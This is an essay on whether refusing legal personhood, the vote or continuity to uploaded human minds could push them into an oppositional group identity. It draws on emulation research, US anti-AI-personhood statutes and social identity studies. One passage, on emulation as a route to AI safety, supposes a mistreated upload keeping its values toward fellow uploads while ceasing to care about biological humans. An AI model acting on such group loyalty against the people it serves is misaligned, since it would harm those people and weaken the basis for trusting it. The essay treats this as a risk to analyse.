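# Would denying personhood to uploaded minds push them into a separate, oppositional identity?

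## What an upload is and what it could be refused

An upload is a computer emulation of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and remember as that person did. Neuroscientists usually call this "whole brain emulation". The biological person whose brain supplied the data is the upload's original. Nobody has made an upload yet. If somebody does, courts, governments and families will have to decide whether it is legally a person, whether it can vote, and whether it is the same person as its original. They could answer no to all three questions. One worry is that uploads would then come to see themselves as a separate people opposed to biological humans.

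### How an upload would be made

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divided the process of uploading a mind into scanning, interpretation and simulation, and researchers still follow that outline. A laboratory scans a brain finely enough to see single synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Software then turns the images into a model that specifies which neuron connects to which, how strongly, and by what rules each one responds. A computer runs the model, connected to a simulated or robotic body that feeds it sights and sounds and carries out its movements. Sandberg and Bostrom thought engineers could do all this without knowing how a brain produces thought, as long as they had the full list of parts and the local rules by which the parts affect one another.

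An emulation differs from a good imitation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might reproduce the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up. A true emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none, because it reproduces the workings that generated the diary.

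The scan would probably destroy the brain. To see synapses, researchers chemically fix the tissue, remove the brain from the skull and cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick. Zanichelli and colleagues describe this as inherently destructive, post-mortem work. Sandberg and Bostrom also discussed non-destructive scanning, so an upload could conceivably exist while the original is still alive. Copying an upload would be easier than making one, since whoever holds the file can run it twice, and Sandberg and Bostrom counted back-up copies among the attractions of uploading. Two running copies would soon differ because of different experiences and noise, though each should stay within the range of what the original might have done.

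As of October 2026, researchers can simulate a fruit fly's nervous system from its measured wiring. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 172,433 neurons in a simulated body that steered to 95% of the odour sources in its arenas. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest volume of human brain imaged at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole.

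Turning images into a working model is the weak step. In the fly model, an odour set off 68% of the cells that store smell memories, against 5 to 10% in a live fly, until Minnick and colleagues weakened one class of synapse by hand. The escape signal also stalled at a junction that is partly electrical in the animal, because the wiring map records only chemical synapses. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is hard to fix because synapses that look alike can behave differently, and nobody yet has large datasets of structure and activity measured in the same tissue, from which a program could learn to infer one from the other. Computing scale is a smaller problem. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes running a network with as many neurons as a human brain, 86 billion, but its connections were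 derived from MRI scans and not from any one person's synapses, so it is not an upload of anyone. Forecasts run to decades, and *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) places a functional digital twin of the human brain twenty years away.

### Three things to refuse

Suppose the technology works, and that Ruth Dunmore, an invented 58-year-old surveyor, learns she is dying. She owns half a house with her husband Martin, has a grown daughter, owes money on a bank loan, and votes in every election. She pays a firm to scan her brain. The scan destroys her brain. Some weeks later the firm starts the emulation, which remembers signing the consent form and arguing with the daughter in March, and believes it is Ruth.

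Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold rights and duties in law, such as owning property, making contracts and suing. Ruth took hers for granted. If the state refuses it to her upload, the upload cannot rent the computer it runs on or own the wages it earns from surveying. In practice the upload would probably be someone's property. The firm could pause it or sell a copy, and the upload could not take the firm to court. Someone else would have to be willing to sue, and would need a legal right of their own as grounds.

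A state could grant all of that and still refuse uploads the vote. Ruth's upload could then keep a bank account and sue the firm. But Ruth had voted for forty years, and her upload could only petition lawmakers, even about a bill on when a firm may switch an upload off. A state might refuse the vote without any contempt for uploads, for example because a candidate's supporter could make a thousand copies of herself before polling day.

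Recognition of continuity means treating the upload as the same person as its original, with the same name, property, marriage and obligations. The state could grant Ruth's upload personhood and the vote but register her as a new person, created on the day the firm first ran the file. She could then buy a house, but her half of the old one would have gone to Martin and the daughter under the will. Martin would be a widower, free to remarry. The estate would have paid off the loan, so refusing continuity would also free her from that debt. The people around her can grant or refuse continuity whatever the state decides. Martin might call her Ruth even if her certificate says she is someone new, or he might accept a court's ruling that she is his wife and never speak to her again.

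These refusals are separable, but recognizing the upload as the original person tends to bring personhood and the vote with it. If the upload is Ruth, then she was already a legal person and a voter, and the state would need a reason to take away either status. Granting the upload personhood or the vote would not settle whether it is Ruth. In some cases, copying makes full recognition impossible. If the firm starts two copies, they cannot both own Ruth's one half-share in the house, and if the scan had spared the original, the living Ruth would object to either of them moving in. Some refusals of continuity would therefore not require hostility to uploads.

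The technical literature mostly does not address these questions, but Sandberg and Bostrom included them in their scale of success. Above the emulation of an individual brain, which keeps most of that person's memories and skills, they placed an emulation that can "fill and be accepted into" a social role, one that has conscious experience, and one that truly continues the original person. They then set those levels aside as too hard to pin down. Success at the social-role level depends on other people's acceptance. An upload could match Ruth in every measurable respect and still fail at that level because nobody would employ it as a surveyor.

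### Social identity

For Ruth's troubles to lead to a separate people, something has to make one person's treatment a matter of group membership. Social identity theory is the best-known account of how that happens. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) starts from the fact that people sort themselves and others into categories such as nations, religions, trades and football supporters. A person's social identity is the part of their self-image that comes from the categories they see themselves as belonging to. Group identification is how far someone counts a group as part of who they are and feels attached to it.

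The theory grew out of experiments with groups made as meaningless as possible. Researchers assigned participants to one of two groups on a trivial pretext or, in one study, openly at random. Participants knew the others only by code number and group. Each then divided money between pairs of other participants, keeping none for themselves. They favoured their own group, and tended to accept less money for it when doing so widened its lead over the other group. Many choices were also fair, and the sums were small, so this favouritism fell short of enmity. Tajfel and Turner held that rating another group lower is distinct from hostility towards it.

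Status, in this theory, is a group's rank on whatever people compare, and members of a low-ranked group take less pride in belonging to it. They can respond by leaving for a better-placed group, by changing the comparison (new standards, or a different group to measure against), or by competing directly with the group above. Where leaving is easy, people leave one by one and the group weakens. Where it is not, Tajfel and Turner expected a low-ranked group to reject its position fastest when members see it as both unjust and open to change. They were trying to explain why Black Americans, French Canadians and Maori, who in older studies had often rated the dominant group favourably and their own poorly, reversed that pattern within about a decade. The reversal frequently came while material deprivation was easing, so bad treatment alone could not be the cause.

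Most people belong to groups within larger groups. A French Canadian is also a Canadian, and that wider identity gives the minority and the majority something in common to appeal to. For uploads and biological humans, the wider identity would be humanity, provided both sides agree that uploads belong to it.

Uploads fit the theory awkwardly. The minorities that Tajfel and Turner discussed already had a shared past, and often a shared language or region. Ruth's upload starts with only her 58 years of memories as a biological human. There may be no other uploads to meet when it starts, and the only people it regards as its own are biological. At first, then, "uploads" is a category used by other people and the state. Tajfel and Turner wrote that it is not enough for others to define people as a group, because the members must also take the definition into their self-image. They added that an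 outside definition that everyone shares can, in the long run, become a powerful cause of how a group defines itself. It is hard to guess how long that would take for people who begin with a complete human life behind them.

Sandberg and Bostrom's strictest test for filling a social role is that people who knew the original cannot tell the emulation's answers from that person's. An upload that met this test would also have an unusual way to leave the group, because it could pass for biological in writing or by telephone. A compulsory register of uploads would prevent this.

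### From refusal to opposition

Refusal would lead to hostility only through a series of steps, any of which might not happen. Uploads would first have to perceive that biological humans reject them as a group, then identify more with other uploads or less with humanity, and then turn to opposition.

Ruth's upload might not see her treatment as a rejection of uploads as a group. A registrar who will not correct her certificate could be slow or badly briefed, and one person's bad luck gives her no reason to feel kinship with other uploads. Even if she sees a clear pattern, she may think it fair. Perceived legitimacy, or whether people who are treated worse think the treatment is justified, matters a good deal here. A woman who worried about copied voters before her scan might well still worry about them afterwards.

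If she does see an unjust rejection of her kind, she could come to identify with other uploads. The rejection-identification model proposes that human minorities who see pervasive prejudice respond this way, and that the new attachment softens some of the hurt. She could also withdraw from humanity and stop counting herself as human, which psychologists call disidentification, with or without feeling any bond with other uploads. Or she might do neither and insist more strongly that she is Ruth Dunmore, and human.

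A group can have a separate identity, with its own customs and company, and still live peacefully alongside the majority. Its identity becomes oppositional when hostility to the majority and refusal of its norms become part of it. In 1979 Tajfel and Turner guessed that difference turns into open conflict when one group blocks another's efforts to gain standing, but they said this prediction still needed testing.

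The chain does not depend on whether uploads are conscious. An emulation that reproduces Ruth's responses would react to rejection roughly as Ruth would have, resentment included, even if it had no experiences. Whether the refusal would wrong the upload does depend on consciousness, but that is a separate question.

An upload's behaviour matters especially to people who want emulation for the sake of safety. Zanichelli and colleagues report that some expect emulation to lead to AI systems built like human minds, which could make it easier to align machine behaviour with human values. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* was written by someone who took up the subject mainly for that reason and is now less certain, given how fast AI has moved. Designers have to instil values in a new AI and may fail, whereas an upload would start with a person's values. But the way it is treated later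 could change whom it applies those values to. Suppose Ruth was honest and generous, and her upload then spends ten years as a firm's property, with no vote and a husband who will not answer its messages. It could remain honest and generous towards other uploads but not towards biological humans. The safety argument depends on uploads still caring about people who did not upload, and the group loyalties copied with the rest of the brain could weaken that care.

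## Legal personhood and the vote: how uploads could be refused them, and the reasons given

A state could refuse uploads personhood by leaving its law unchanged. The law now treats living human beings and organisations such as companies and trusts as persons, and Ruth Dunmore's upload is neither. Ruth's personhood would have ended when she died in the scan, and the firm would own the emulation, a file on its computers, as it owns its other software.

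A judge could in principle decide that the upload is a person anyway. Martin's *Three Prong Bundle Theory* sets out a test of personhood for digital minds, including uploaded humans. He starts from a remark by Katherine Forrest, a former judge, that US law has never had a single definition of "person". He also cites the law professor Nadia Banteka's complaint that courts have often reasoned in a circle, finding that something is a person because it can sue, when only persons can sue. Martin instead asks whether the entity could come to understand the right and choose to exercise it, a test he borrows from a US Supreme Court case about a comatose woman on life support. Ruth's upload would pass easily for most rights, since it remembers forty years of signing contracts and voting.

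Martin then asks about duties, where uploads do worse. Courts have never had to ask whether they can enforce a penalty against a person, because human beings have one body and companies have assets. Uploads create what he calls an enforcement gap. If Ruth's upload broke a contract, a court could take money from its account. If it committed a crime, the court could shut down the copy on trial while another ran on a server abroad. Martin's test is only a proposal, and a judge who found it unpersuasive could return to the default.

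### Signing it away

A firm could also write the refusal into its terms of service. *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (2021), by the legal scholars Marinotti and Lubin, examines this possibility in "Upload", an Amazon comedy series in which companies copy dying customers into a digital afterlife. The hero, Nathan, accepts the terms on a hospital gurney and so gives up legal personhood, property, the ability to make contracts and any recourse to the courts. His girlfriend holds the account, so she controls what he wears and eats. The company, Horizen, owns whatever he creates and can delete him if she stops paying.

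Marinotti and Lubin think current law would do little to prevent this. The terms are a contract of adhesion, which a customer can only take or leave. California courts enforce such contracts unless the results are overly harsh or one-sided. In the series, the courts do not regard uploads as persons, so nothing Horizen does to them counts as harsh treatment of anyone. The uploads remain bound by the terms but cannot sue when Horizen breaks them.

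The contract probably matters less in this story than it seems to. Courts do not let living people sign themselves into slavery, and Nathan loses his standing by signing only because the law already ignores uploads. A real firm would also struggle to keep its position consistent. If the upload is Ruth, it has her existing claim to personhood, and if it is somebody new, Ruth's agreement cannot bind it. Still, the signature might weigh on the upload even if a court threw it out, because the upload would remember signing.

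### Statutes against AI personhood

US states have begun passing laws that deny personhood to artificial intelligence, and the wording of some would cover uploads. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, traces the first of these laws to Idaho in 2022, where its sponsor warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The Idaho law also denied personhood to animals, the environment and inanimate objects. Utah passed a similar law in 2024.

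According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), by September 2026 legislators had introduced bills to ban AI personhood in twelve states and enacted four, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The article describes all four as bans. Liebman reads North Dakota's differently, and his reading is more careful, because legislators there removed the prohibition before passing the bill, leaving a general definition of "person".

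Elsewhere the bills have mostly stalled. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that it went no further in the Senate. Missouri's had cleared House committees by the same month, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). Thad Claggett, who sponsors Ohio's bill, also chairs the committee that has held three hearings on it. Late in 2026 he described none of the committee's eight AI bills as ready for a vote, according to WOWO's *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline*. A Kentucky legislator has asked for a bill to be drafted for 2027.

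The table tests the four laws and the Ohio bill against an emulated human.

| State | Position in late 2026 | Wording that matters | Would it cover an upload? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | No grant of personhood to "artificial intelligence" or "inanimate objects" | Arguable, since the law defines neither term |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | General definition of "person", with no ban | Not expressly |
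| Utah | Law since 2024, under challenge in court | Government bodies may neither grant nor recognise personhood in artificial intelligence | Yes, if a court classes the upload as artificial intelligence |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | "Person" excludes software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine | Almost certainly |
| Ohio | Bill in committee | Covers software that simulates humanlike cognitive functions by computational methods | Yes, nearly word for word |

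Lawyers for Ruth's upload would have the most room to argue in Idaho. They could say that the upload is not an artificial intelligence, because nobody designed it. They could also say that they are not asking the state to grant Ruth anything, because she was already a person. The second argument would be harder to make in Utah, where the law forbids officials to recognise personhood as well as to grant it. The first might still work there, because the sponsor summed up his bill as limiting personhood to human beings, and Ruth's upload would claim to be one.

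Neither argument helps an upload in Tennessee, because an upload is a software program, whatever else it may be. LegiList's *SB 837* records an earlier, even stricter version of the bill, which would have defined a "natural person" as a living member of the species *Homo sapiens*. In April 2026 the Senate replaced that text with the plain exclusion of software and machines. An upload in a simulated or robotic body would not have qualified as a person under either version.

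Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* gives the fullest account of what exclusion would mean. If it passed, Ruth's upload would be nonsentient for all purposes of Ohio law. Martin could not remain married to the upload, because any such union would be void, and the upload could not serve as a company director or manager. If the firm hired it out as a surveyor in Columbus, the fees would belong to the firm, as the system's developer, deployer or operator. If the upload got a boundary wrong and a building went up on the neighbour's land, the firm or its client would answer for the harm. Owners would also have to supervise any system whose output could affect property or safety, and could be liable for negligence if they did not, so the firm would take a legal risk by letting the upload work unsupervised.

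An upload could avoid some of this under existing law. AI Frontiers points out that the law does not settle whether a non-person can run a corporation, which is itself a legal person. Ruth could put her savings into a company before the scan and arrange for her upload to direct it, with her daughter holding the shares. That would give the upload something like a bank account for as long as her daughter cooperated.

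### The reasons legislators give

The reasons on record concern chatbots, companies and religion. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to stop companies shifting blame for accidents onto their AI. Claggett gave a similar reason in Ohio. Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) describes his bill as in effect ending "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defence. In Tennessee the sponsors cited robots appointed as chief executives and chatbots on election ballots, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

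The worry about liability is reasonable, but a legislature could address it without denying uploads personhood, by making the firm answer for its upload's mistakes. Employers are routinely liable for harm that their employees do at work, and the employees keep their bank accounts and their right to sue.

When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, Claggett also gave a religious reason. He answered "imago dei", the doctrine that human beings bear God's image. For those who share the doctrine, that settles the case of a chatbot, but it is less clear what it implies for an upload that remembers being baptised. A believer could hold that the image belonged to the living Ruth and did not survive the scan, or that it went wherever her mind went. Legislators in these states also do not generally confine personhood to people who can already think. *Legal Personhood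 of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, notes that the same states have adopted laws treating embryos as people, and that one argument for doing so is what an embryo may become. An upload's argument would instead rest on what it had been.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026) make a more detailed case in *The Rights Monster*, arguing that personhood for current AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. They hold that human-like rights require consciousness, that today's neural networks are unlikely to have it because of their architecture, and that even a conscious one would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because it operates as a swarm. The argument from architecture does not apply as easily to an emulation, which would reproduce the wiring of a particular brain, though someone who thinks consciousness depends on living tissue could still reject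 the upload's claim. The point about swarms applies better, since a firm could run thousands of copies of Ruth.

These statutes may long outlast the concerns behind them. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) found that none of the state measures it examined had a procedure for scientific review or a sunset clause, which would make the law lapse unless legislators renewed it. It suggests a ten-year sunset, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies reports that the science has changed. This might be only a minor improvement for chatbots, but uploads may be decades away, and it could decide whether any legislator considers them before the law applies to them. Without such a provision, the first uploads in Tennessee would be non-persons because of a sentence that lawmakers wrote with ballot chatbots in mind.

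### What a legislature could choose instead

A legislature that considered uploads would have more than two options. In *The Right to be Uploaded*, Muzyka (2013) sorts them by how much standing the upload gets. With the least standing, the upload is property, perhaps an entertainment product or a household servant, and its owner can pause or erase it. A variant treats it like human remains, which the law protects from desecration. The family might then switch the upload on for birthdays and put it away afterwards. Muzyka thinks this could drive anyone insane, which seems right.

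His middle option is protection without personhood. The law would forbid harmful alterations and limit when an owner could dispose of an upload, much as it protects livestock, but the upload would have no power to act for itself. He considers this quite plausible, because lawyers tend to tie humanity to having a body and human parents. It would spare Ruth's upload the worst abuses, but she would still depend on someone else to notice a breach and complain.

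The highest status is full personhood. If the upload also counts as the same person as the original, it keeps the original's fortune and debts, and there is no estate to divide. Muzyka expected early uploads to win this status in court, since anyone who could afford uploading could afford lawyers. But an upload without personhood has no money of its own and cannot hire lawyers. Ruth would have to hire them while alive, leave them funds in a trust, and hope her heirs did not contest it.

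Muzyka proposes three arrangements for when the original is still alive. The firm could keep the upload paused until the original dies. The original could act as the upload's guardian for three to five years, countersigning most of its decisions, and the upload would then become an independent adult. Or the law could treat the upload from the start as an adult descendant, with the same surname and a different first name, but no claim to the original's copyrights or seats on company boards. The last seems the easiest to accept, because it gives the upload full legal standing and takes nothing from the original.

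Under any of these arrangements, a state could still deny uploads the vote, as it does companies and children, even though both can own property and sue.

### The copied voter

The best argument for withholding the vote from uploads is that they could copy themselves to swing an election. In a town where 31,000 people support the mayor and 29,000, including Ruth's upload, support the challenger, the challenger could win by persuading 1,001 of the mayor's supporters to switch. Alternatively, if Ruth's upload and all its copies each copied themselves once a day, there would be 2,048 of them after eleven days. Their 2,047 extra votes would give the challenger a win by 47. If each copy cost $100 a day to run (an invented figure), running the extra copies on polling day would cost about $205,000.

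None of this is fraud in the ordinary sense, because every copy is a competent adult who sincerely prefers the challenger. With enough computers, the same doubling would produce 67 million copies in 26 days, enough to outvote a country of 50 million voters. Hardware is the real limit, so if every copy had an equal vote, power would pass to whoever could pay for the computers, and that might not be the uploads. AI Frontiers raises the case of a company that creates very large numbers of digital persons with the right to vote. A firm that owned ten thousand different uploads could look for the one whose politics suited it and copy only that one.

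An equal vote has always depended on voters being slow to make and hard to design. A child takes eighteen years to become a voter and may well disagree with their parents. In their philosophical essay *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued more generally that mass-produced minds could together have a stronger claim to resources and influence than the whole human population. They thought that failing to respect those claims could be a moral catastrophe, and that respecting them naively could be a disaster for humanity. They called for changes to norms and institutions and for planning about which minds to create, rather than treating exclusion as the obvious answer.

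One objection is that immigration and differences in birth rates already change electorates, and a democracy would be wrong to take the vote from immigrants or from groups with more children for that reason. Copying differs in speed and control, since nobody can bring in two thousand like-minded immigrants within days. A stronger objection is that the argument concerns copies, and an upload that has never copied itself has only the one vote its original had. The argument therefore justifies limiting the votes that copying can add, but not barring every upload.

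The most direct remedy is one vote per lineage, where a lineage means all the copies that descend from one scan. Each of the 2,048 Ruths would cast 1/2,048 of a vote, the town's totals would stay at 31,000 and 29,000, and nobody would gain by copying. But if the shares are always equal, a firm could cut one Ruth's vote to a tenth by starting nine more without asking her. A fairer rule would divide a share only when its holder agrees to make a copy, so that she gives up half of her own share and nobody else loses anything.

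It is also unclear whether a living original should count as part of the lineage. If she did, she would lose part of her vote when the upload started, but if she didn't, every living person could gain a second vote by being scanned. Copies also grow apart. After thirty years in different cities, two copies of Ruth might disagree about everything, yet each would have half a vote while her neighbours had a full one.

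Even under this rule the electorate would change, because uploads need not die. Suppose a country has 50 million living voters, and each year 500,000 of them die and upload. If births keep the number of living voters steady and nobody switches an upload off, there will be as many uploaded lineages as living voters after a hundred years. A biological majority might reasonably worry about that, though it would have a century to adjust.

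A state could instead restrict copying itself, by licensing it or by making new copies wait before they vote. Muzyka's three to five years of guardianship could serve as the waiting period. This would prevent a surge before an election, but a company could make its copies five years early, so the state would also need a cap. To enforce it, officials would have to know what is running on private computers, including those in other countries. Alternatively, the state could put uploads on a separate roll that elects a fixed number of seats, so that copying would only shift power among uploads. But a separate roll would also make "upload" a political category with its own candidates and campaigns, which could encourage uploads to see themselves as a separate people.

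### Public opinion, and which refusals an upload might accept

Legislators would face little pressure from voters to grant uploads personhood or the vote, at least at first. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a report on the state bills, found virtually no organised opposition to them. Survey evidence is more mixed. The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, surveyed a total of 3,500 American adults in 2021 and 2023 about artificial intelligence, morality and sentience. In 2023, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69% supported banning sentient AI.

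Those questions were about AI in general, so they are a weak guide to how people would treat an emulation of someone they knew. Martin and the daughter might be its strongest supporters or its most determined opponents, especially if the house were at stake. Four in ten people already accept rights for a sentient machine, so it is not certain that the public would refuse them to a former neighbour. Some people who support a right to sue might still oppose a right to vote.

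Ruth's upload, which remembers worrying about copied voters, would probably think some of these refusals fair. A shared lineage vote, or a waiting period for new copies, would restrict it only as far as it could swamp an election. It could also see why its firm should pay for its professional mistakes. A complete ban on voting is harder to judge. If officials can't reliably tell how many copies exist, the ban is crude but has a reason. If they can tell, and they know that this upload has never been copied, the worry about copied voters is no longer a reason to refuse it a vote.

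Refusing an upload legal personhood would be much harder to justify to it than refusing it the vote. The risk that uploads could multiply their votes by copying themselves is no reason to deny one a bank account or access to the courts. A statute classing uploads as nonsentient would contradict what the upload believes from its own experience, and would do so without anyone having examined that upload. Someone who doubts that emulations are conscious could at least explain why, and the upload might respect that while disagreeing, perhaps having shared the doubt before the scan. It would have less reason to respect a refusal that persisted only because nobody had changed the law, or one in the terms of service of a firm that profited from it.

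## How perceived discrimination strengthens identification with a minority

If Tennessee classed Ruth Dunmore's upload as a non-person, the upload would probably think that unfair, but it would not yet have a reason to care about other uploads. It could resent the legislature, the firm and Martin as someone resents an insurer who won't pay. The unfairness would have to produce some attachment to other uploads before it could think of them as "we". Psychologists have studied this step in human minorities for decades, and most of the recent work tests the rejection-identification model.

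### Two effects that pull in opposite directions

Branscombe, Schmitt and Harvey (1999), in *Perceiving Pervasive Discrimination Among African Americans*, proposed the model in response to a puzzle about self-esteem. Several theories predicted that members of stigmatised groups would have low self-esteem, because people tend to absorb others' views of them. But in 1989 the psychologists Jennifer Crocker and Brenda Major pointed out that researchers rarely found this. They suggested that people protect their self-esteem by blaming setbacks on prejudice. A woman who believes that a sexist turned her down for a job doesn't have to conclude that she was a bad candidate.

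Branscombe and colleagues thought blaming prejudice might comfort someone after a single setback but not after a lifetime of them. If one bigot treats someone badly, she can expect better from the next person. If she expects to meet bigots at the bank, the police station and the letting agency, she has little control over what happens to her. The model therefore applies to prejudice that people see as stable and pervasive. It would fit Ruth's upload only after the upload came to expect the same refusal, for the same reason, from every bank, court and employer.

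The other half of the model is that people want some group to accept them, and when the dominant group will not, their own may be the best one available. The authors call this "love the one you're with". Their own group gives them company and a standard by which they have worth, so attachment to it should restore some of the well-being that rejection took away.

The two halves add up as follows:

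total effect = direct effect + (a × b)

The direct effect is the harm that perceived prejudice does to well-being. Perceived prejudice also raises identification with the minority, by an amount *a*, and identification raises well-being, by an amount *b*. In an invented example, the direct effect is −0.50, *a* is 0.40 and *b* is 0.50. The indirect effect is then 0.40 × 0.50 = +0.20 and the total effect is −0.30, so identification offsets two fifths of the harm. With a larger *a* or *b*, the total could be close to zero, and a researcher who looked only at prejudice and well-being might wrongly conclude that prejudice was harmless.

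The question about uploads depends mostly on *a*, the step from feeling rejected to feeling attached to others who share the rejection. It could be large even if *b* were zero and the attachment comforted nobody.

### The 1999 questionnaire

Branscombe and colleagues tested the model on 139 African Americans, who filled in a questionnaire at the request of an African American man. About half were introductory psychology students. The others came from the Black Student Union, local churches and other mainly African American organisations.

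Participants read ten short scenarios and rated how far racial prejudice would explain each one, from 0% to 100%. In one, a waiter in an expensive restaurant serves everybody else first. The average rating was 62%, ranging from 47% for a boss who says the participant is doing worse than colleagues to 82% for an estate agent who shows the buyer homes only in Black neighbourhoods. Two further items covered the past, including how far participants felt they were personally "a victim of society because of my race". A separate group of 34 African Americans had rated such treatment as very unfair when prejudice was the reason for it, so its perceived legitimacy was low.

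Participants also rated their attachment to their ethnic group, their hostility toward Whites, and their well-being. The table gives the most relevant raw correlations.

| | Identification with own group | Hostility toward Whites | Personal self-esteem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected prejudice (ten scenarios) | .09 (not significant) | .43 | −.09 (not significant) |
| Past discrimination | .26 | .43 | −.09 (not significant) |
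| Identification with own group | | .35 | .20 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Past discrimination and identification shared about 7% of their variation. Expected prejudice and identification shared less than 1%, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size.

This result fits the model poorly, because the ten scenarios were supposed to measure how much people expect prejudice everywhere, and in the model that expectation drives people toward their group. One possible reason is that identification had little room to rise. The average was already 3.32 on a scale that stopped at 4, perhaps because the researchers recruited so many people through Black organisations. Another is that people attach themselves to a group more because of what has already happened to them than because of what they expect.

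Hostility was much more closely tied to both measures of prejudice, with about 18% of the variation in common. So participants who perceived more prejudice differed from the others mainly in how they felt about Whites, and only slightly in how attached they were to other African Americans.

Support for the model came from a further analysis of the 130 people with complete answers. Branscombe and colleagues combined expected and past prejudice into one underlying factor, then used structural equation modelling to estimate the strengths of all the model's links together, choosing the values that best reproduced the observed correlations. Every link was significant and in the predicted direction, including the one from perceived prejudice to identification. The total effect of perceived prejudice was −.26 on personal well-being and −.16 on collective well-being, which is how good people feel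 about the groups they belong to. Even with the help of identification, someone one standard deviation above average in perceived prejudice would be about a quarter of a standard deviation below average in personal well-being.

These totals are fairly rough. When the researchers removed identification and hostility from the model, leaving only prejudice and well-being, the effects were −.15 and −.19, and neither was significant. Adding an indirect route should split a total effect into parts without changing its size. The total probably changed here because the program estimated the merged prejudice factor partly from its link with hostility, so the factor represented something slightly different in each model.

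### Does identification make people see more prejudice?

Identifying with a minority might also make people perceive more discrimination. Crocker and Major suggested that people who identify strongly with a minority are more likely to blame a setback on prejudice. Suppose a bank turns down two copies of Ruth's upload without giving a reason. One copy has joined an association of uploads and read about forty similar cases in its newsletter, so it sees a pattern. The other assumes that somebody lost the form. In a survey, the member would score higher on both identification and perceived discrimination, but it joined the association before it perceived the discrimination.

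Branscombe and colleagues tried to test this by adding a second arrow, from identification back to perceived prejudice. It was weak (.06) and not significant, while the original arrow remained significant, so they concluded that the effect runs mainly from prejudice to identification. They also tested whether unhappy people see more prejudice, but rejected the idea because that arrow (−.24) was not significant either.

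I would not put much weight on either test.

The participants answered every question on one occasion, so the correlation can't show whether prejudice raises identification, identification raises perceived prejudice, or something else, such as growing up with politically active parents, raises both. Software can estimate an effect in each direction from one correlation only by relying on assumptions about the other paths in the model. Adding a path normally uses up a degree of freedom, but the revised model had one more than the original, so the two must have differed in some other way. In a sample of 130, an effect can also be real without being statistically significant, and the rejected estimate of −.24 is almost as large as the −.26 that the researchers reported as the harm of prejudice. They acknowledged that the rival models also fitted the data and that a correlational design calls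 for caution about causes.

Other researchers have found signs of the reverse effect. In *The costs of peer ethnic discrimination*, Karataş, Vietze and colleagues (2026) compare the rejection-identification model with the rival identification-attribution model, in which adolescents who explore their ethnic identity learn about their group's history and so become better at recognising discrimination. They cite a 2003 finding by Robert Sellers and Nicole Shelton that young American adults perceived more discrimination if their ethnic identity mattered more to them.

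*Researching identity in the imposed boundaries of the nation state* (2024) reports that Kurds with a stronger ethnic identity perceived more discrimination against Kurds, as both models would predict. Turks with a stronger identity perceived less of it. Rejection cannot explain the Turkish result, because the Turks were not facing this discrimination. Their identity more plausibly shaped what they noticed or were willing to admit. Yip (2018), in *Ethnic/Racial Identity—A Double-Edged Sword?*, reviewed the research on this age group and concluded that identity and discrimination influence each other as young people grow up.

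The reverse effect would probably matter less for a refusal written into law. Branscombe and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous scenarios, which leave the most room for identity to affect interpretation. An upload would not need to feel any kinship with other uploads to understand a statute that excludes software from the definition of a person. But once the statute gave it a reason to seek out other uploads, it might also begin to see prejudice in unexplained refusals, and the two effects could reinforce each other.

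### Experiments and panels

An experiment can settle whether perceived discrimination causes identification or the reverse, because researchers control how much discrimination participants perceive. *Rebels with a Cause* (Jetten, Branscombe and colleagues, 2001) reports two studies of people with body piercings. In the first, which was correlational, those who perceived more discrimination identified more with other pierced people, and this identification accounted for their greater efforts to set the group apart from the mainstream. In the second, the researchers manipulated how much discrimination participants perceived, and identification rose as a result. The 1999 article describes this manipulation as a change in how much discrimination participants expected in future, which the ten scenarios had failed to link to identification.

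The experiment shows that expecting discrimination can cause identification, but not that the effect would be large or lasting outside a laboratory. People choose to get piercings and can usually take them out, and those who keep them may partly enjoy being different from the mainstream. An upload might not enjoy being different at all. Still, pierced people have no common ancestry or language, so the effect does not seem to need much shared history. The researchers later added a condition in *Rebels without a cause* (Jetten, Schmitt and Branscombe, 2013). As its full title indicates, discrimination that people think is legitimate harms their commitment to the group.

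The source of the discrimination may also matter. A 2022 article in Exaly's *Jolanda Jetten publications by year* reports that people who believed conspiracy theories identified more as "conspiracy theorists" when they perceived discrimination from powerholders, but not when they perceived it from the general public. Most people apply that label to others, usually as an insult. If people can adopt it under official pressure, uploaded minds might also adopt the label "upload".

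Panel studies survey the same people repeatedly, so researchers can check whether discrimination predicts later identification after accounting for how strongly people identified at first. Ramos, Cassidy and colleagues (2012), in *A longitudinal investigation of the rejection-identification hypothesis*, followed 113 international students for two years. Perceived discrimination predicted later identification with the minority, but identification did not predict later perceived discrimination. The effect appeared only in the cognitive side of identification, which roughly means thinking of oneself as a member rather than feeling warmly about it.

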